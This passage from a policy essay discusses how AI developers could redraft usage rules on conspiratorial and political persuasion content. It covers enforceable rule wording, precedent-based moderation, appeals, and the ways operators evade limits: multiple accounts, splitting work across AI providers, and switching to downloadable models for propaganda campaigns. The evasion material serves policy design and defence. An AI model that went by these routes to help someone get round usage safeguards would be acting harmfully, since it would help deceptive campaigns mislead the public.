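*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) argues that the deeper disagreement is about how strictly a legal system should follow the wording of its rules, and that different systems can reasonably choose differently. A company could let reviewers use a rule's purpose to excuse the secretary, but not to punish somebody whose conduct the wording doesn't cover. Some consultants would escape punishment until the company improved the wording, but users could rely on the text.

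In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026), researchers at Reddit had a language model audit moderation decisions against the site's written rules. The model labeled the rules ambiguous in 18.3% of a random sample of 26,902 decisions. The researchers then audited 37,286 decisions under three versions of the same community rules, and ambiguity fell by 10.8 percentage points as the rules became more detailed. More detail therefore seems to reduce ambiguity without eliminating it, though these figures reflect a single model's judgments, and people might find more or less ambiguity.

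### Redrafting "conspiratorial narratives"

Anthropic forbids users to create, spread or amplify "conspiratorial narratives meant to target a specific group, individual, or entity". This rule could cover a reporter's true story about two councillors who rigged the bidding for a dam (see the section on vagueness).

A rule on persuasion should name the harm it is meant to prevent. "Conspiratorial" describes a type of story, and many such stories are true. The most likely harm is that someone fabricates evidence and people suffer for something they didn't do. Other clauses in Anthropic's policy already cover harassment, hatred, incitement to violence, and "deceptive or misleading information" about a person or group, so Anthropic could delete the clause on conspiracies. If Anthropic keeps it, the clause would be most useful for prohibiting fabricated evidence.

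The rule would have to list the elements of a violation. A text would break the rule only if it accused an identifiable target of secret and serious wrongdoing, used invented evidence, and was meant to be believed.

To be enforceable, a rule on persuasion would have to depend on facts the company can see, such as what the user asks the model to make up. The company can't find out whether the councillors took a bribe or what the user believes.

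| What the drafters care about | Why the company can't see it | What it can check instead |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the accusation is false | It would have to investigate the alleged plot | Whether the model has to invent the evidence |
| Whether the user means to deceive | Intent is often unstated | Whether the text carries a label telling readers it is made up |
| Whether the target will suffer | Any harm comes after publication | Whether the text identifies the target and alleges something serious |

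With these substitutions, the rule would not stop a forger who supplies his own fake email and asks for an article about it, because the model invents nothing. It would also not stop a sincere believer who argues from real documents to an absurd conclusion. The second gap is deliberate, because a company has no reliable way to tell him from the reporter.

The rule would need examples of requests it allows and requests it forbids. It would allow the reporter to get help with her story, whether or not the story later turns out to be true, and a historian to get a summary of a forged document that people once used to stir up hatred. It would forbid requests for a fake email in which a councillor accepts a bribe, or for invented accounts from ten witnesses to a meeting. The most useful examples are close to the boundary. For instance, if the reporter asks the model to fill in what the councillor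 "probably said", the model may offer openly labelled speculation but may not write it as a quotation.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of detail helps. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models progressively fuller versions of the rules of the social network Bluesky. Adding each violation's detailed scope and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and brought their verdicts closer to those of human annotators. Bluesky's labels cover content such as nudity and threats, so the result might not hold for rules on persuasion.

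**The rule should include an exception for satire and research.** Anthropic's exemption for disclosed parody, satire and fiction doesn't extend to its clause on conspiracies. Anyone can claim to be a satirist or a researcher, and the claim is hard to check, so the exception should depend on a label in the text, which the company can see. A lecturer who wants a fake bribery email for a class on forgery could have one that includes a line saying a model invented it. If she deleted the line, she would be knowingly breaking the rule.

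The clause might now read:

> Do not use the model to invent evidence that an identifiable person or group has secretly committed serious wrongdoing, unless the text carries a label telling readers that the evidence is invented. Do not remove the label before publishing. "Evidence" means documents, quotations, images, data and witness accounts. "Serious wrongdoing" means a crime or a breach of public duty. You may report, argue or speculate about wrongdoing from material you supply.

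The redrafted rule is more than four times as long as the original. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from whether its content is set in advance, and by the first measure this rule is fairly complicated. But a reporter can apply it to her own request without guessing what a reviewer thinks of her theory. The answer also stays the same when respectable opinion changes, as it did in 2021 on the origins of Covid-19. The rule still has borderline cases. Readers might disagree, for example, about whether an estimate that the model supplies counts as invented data, and nobody has tested this wording on a panel.

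The severity of a sanction should depend on how strong the evidence is that the user intends to deceive. A request to invent evidence, with no sign of its purpose, justifies only a refusal or an offer of a labelled version. If the user repeatedly asks to remove the label, the company could send a warning or limit the account. It should suspend the account only after the user says he will pass the text off as real or investigators find it in print. Anthropic already has these sanctions, so the drafters would only have to specify the evidence required for each.

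O'Herlihy and Català propose a similar principle for automation. A moderation system would act by itself only on groups of decisions in which the auditor can defend at least 90% under the rules and finds no more than 15% ambiguous. People would decide the rest. On Reddit's past decisions, this would have automated 78.6% of cases and, by their measure, cut risk by 64.9%. Reddit had not deployed the system when they wrote.

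### Eight requests under three rules

A redraft can only be as good as the kind of fact it depends on. Take three simple rules:

- *Topic ban*: no text that argues for or against a candidate, party, ballot measure or government policy.
- *Scale limit*: no more than 50 political texts from one account in a week.
- *Deception rule*: no text that misleads readers about who is speaking, how many people agree, or when and how to vote. Labelled satire is exempt.

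Suppose the company receives eight requests. It should refuse two, the 40 comments under invented names and the false polling date. The other six are legitimate, though some readers will dislike them. The last column shows the deception rule's results when the company knows only what the user typed.

| Request | Topic ban | Scale limit | Deception rule, all facts known | Deception rule, request only |
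|---|---|---|---|---|
| Op-ed on a ballot measure | Wrongly forbids | Rightly allows | Rightly allows | Rightly allows |
| Union's email urging 12,000 members to back a wage measure | Wrongly forbids | Rightly allows | Rightly allows | Rightly allows |
| 500 personalised letters about the dam for residents who have agreed to sign | Wrongly forbids | Wrongly forbids | Rightly allows | May wrongly forbid |
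| 40 comments on the dam under invented names | Rightly forbids | Wrongly allows | Rightly forbids | Wrongly allows if the user adds the names later |
| Satire of a candidate | Wrongly forbids | Rightly allows | Rightly allows | May wrongly forbid if the user adds the label later |
| Translation of a state-media editorial for a researcher | Wrongly forbids | Rightly allows | Rightly allows | May wrongly forbid |
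| Text message giving a false polling date | Wrongly allows | Wrongly allows | Rightly forbids | Rightly forbids |
| Speech calling for a general strike against a pension law | Wrongly forbids | Rightly allows | Rightly allows | Rightly allows |
| **Wrongly forbids / wrongly allows** | **6 / 1** | **1 / 2** | **0 / 0** | **Up to 3 / up to 1** |

The topic ban serves even its own purpose poorly. It blocks six honest users but allows the message with the false polling date, because that message doesn't argue for any candidate. It also forbids the strike speech, which mentions no crime and deceives no one.

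Changing the number would not fix the scale limit. Any cap low enough to block the dishonest request for 40 comments would also block the honest request for 500 letters. The union's email would also count as one text, because the company sees the draft but not the 12,000 inboxes it goes to. OpenAI partly addresses this by forbidding customers to connect campaign messages to outside distribution tools. It can see those connections when they run through its own service.

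The deception rule gives the right result on all eight requests when the enforcer knows everything, partly because none of them is a hard case about political facts. When the enforcer sees only the request, the rule may give the wrong result on four. In the case of the translated editorial, for example, a researcher and a propagandist who wants to republish it under a local byline would both paste in the same article and ask for good English.

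A numerical limit can still be useful if exceeding it prompts a question instead of a penalty. When an account asks for its fifty-first letter, the company could ask who will sign the letters and have the user confirm that each person has agreed, which takes an honest user about a minute. A consultant can lie, but he then can't claim to have misread the rule, and if the letters turn up under invented names, the company can compare them with his statement. For the residents' secretary, this is much less work than collecting forty signatures to get her account back.

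### Decisions, guidance and appeals

When reviewers decide a borderline case, the next reviewer could use their decision as a precedent. But past decisions leave doubt about which features of a case mattered. Hart compared precedent to a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to watch. The son has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses or where he puts the hat afterwards.

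*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system that researchers at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu built on this principle. The system stores 40,000 decided cases. When a new post arrives, it finds the 16 most similar cases and takes a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough. If none is, a person decides. Staff change the policy by relabeling the cases, without changing the models. The researchers tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, 10,000 of which changed label when the policy changed. Under both policies, the system beat the alternatives they tried, reaching up to 86.8% precision and 90.1% recall.

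Sending unfamiliar cases to a person is a good idea that any company could copy. But unlike a court, the system stores the reasons for each decision only for auditors to read, and they have no effect on the vote. A judge might distinguish two sets of forty nearly identical letters because real people signed one set, but a system that measures similarity would match them almost perfectly. A company can also change the rules by relabelling cases, without changing any text that users can read. If it relabelled a fifth of its cases and published nothing, customers would learn of the new policy when the system refused their requests.

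Precedents also don't reliably improve on good written rules. In the Bluesky study, Majumdar and colleagues found that the best method using past decisions scored 0.59 on F1, against 0.60 for written rules. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts in that test were violations, too few for the difference to be meaningful, but using past decisions took about three times as long and cost three times as much with the leading models. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, added the five most similar past cases to the written rules. One model generally got better at picking the rule that a post had broken. Another often flagged more or fewer posts but got no better at telling violations from permitted posts.

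The best use of decided cases may therefore be to publish them. OpenAI's help page on campaigning already lists permitted and prohibited uses, which is more guidance than most clauses get. For instance, it lets a campaign brainstorm slogans that somebody will deliver in person. But it doesn't include decisions on close cases, with reasons. A volunteer would learn more about what "scaled" means from "We allowed a school-board candidate to send one email to sixty neighbours, because she wrote a single version" than from another ten obvious examples. The company would have to remove identifying details, because chatbot conversations, unlike public posts, are private.

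Users also need someone other than the original enforcer to hear their side. The Oversight Board is the closest existing example, since it can overrule Meta on individual posts and publishes its reasons. No AI developer appears to have given an outside body the same power over suspended accounts. The Board is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta, as Bell reported in *The Oversight Board Says Leading AI Models Might Be Restricting Free Expression* (2026). On 1 October 2026, it published an open letter to AI builders, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced guidance for any company that moderates with language models and asked the public how appeals should work. The Board will draw on confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system.

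An outside panel could not hear all of the roughly 52,000 appeals that Anthropic received in half a year. It could decide a few dozen that raise new questions and let the company apply those rulings to the rest. It would also need a fast procedure for the weeks before a vote, because a ruling in January would do little for the residents' secretary if the county voted in November. Perhaps the account could be restored with a low limit on output while the panel decides.

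### Getting round the rule

A consultant who meets a limit of 50 texts can open ten accounts. Anthropic bans using several accounts to avoid detection or get past its safeguards, and shared payment details or templates may expose the consultant. But ten neighbours who each write 50 letters from home would look much the same, especially if they had agreed on a template at a meeting. This is another reason why exceeding the limit should only prompt a question. If the rule bans invented names, the consultant gains less by splitting the work, because each letter with an invented name breaks the rule, however many there are. Splitting the work between two AI companies is more effective because neither sees all of it, unless they exchange tips as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the Kenyan case.

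Another objection is that deception often comes to light only after publication. This is true of letters published under invented names, so the rule should forbid users to publish under such names, as well as forbidding requests that mention them. The company can then act on evidence that arrives weeks later. That is too late to stop those letters, but suspending the user may prevent more. False polling dates have to be caught before publication, because the damage is done by the time anyone complains, but the company can check the date against the official one before the model writes anything.

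Better drafting can't solve the harder problem of freely downloadable models. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, ran small models on ordinary hardware and gave them eight political characters, such as an aggressive, sarcastic man of the far right. The models wrote 11,520 replies to real online debates. The choice of character explained the results better than the choice of model, so an operator loses little by picking a model with no usage rules. One of the models that wrote the replies also graded them all, and the study didn't test whether the replies persuaded anyone. But the study supports Olejnik's conclusion that defenders should worry less about access to models and more about disrupting campaigns.

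OpenAI and Anthropic have banned accounts run by Russian and Chinese covert operators, so at least some operators use hosted models. Olejnik also reasoned that they would avoid these models because the company might discover them, but convenience seems to matter to propagandists too. A usage policy can still reach those who choose hosted models for convenience.

Open models reduce the harm a company should be willing to impose on honest users. The previous section's formula, W / (W + H), gives the probability of a violation above which a company should act on a flag. If a wrongful penalty (W) and a missed violation (H) are equally harmful, that threshold is 50%. If four in five blocked operators carry on with a downloaded model, blocking prevents only a fifth of the harm, and the threshold rises to 1 / 1.2, or about 83%. The residents' secretary is much less likely to install a model on her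 own computer, so a broad rule would stop her but delay the consultant by only an afternoon.

When an operator does switch, the developer also loses sight of the drafts and status reports that have exposed several campaigns. The platforms that carry the posts can still see them. Olejnik thinks platforms should look for accounts that are too consistent, since his artificial partisans kept up their opinions and tone more steadily than he would expect of people.
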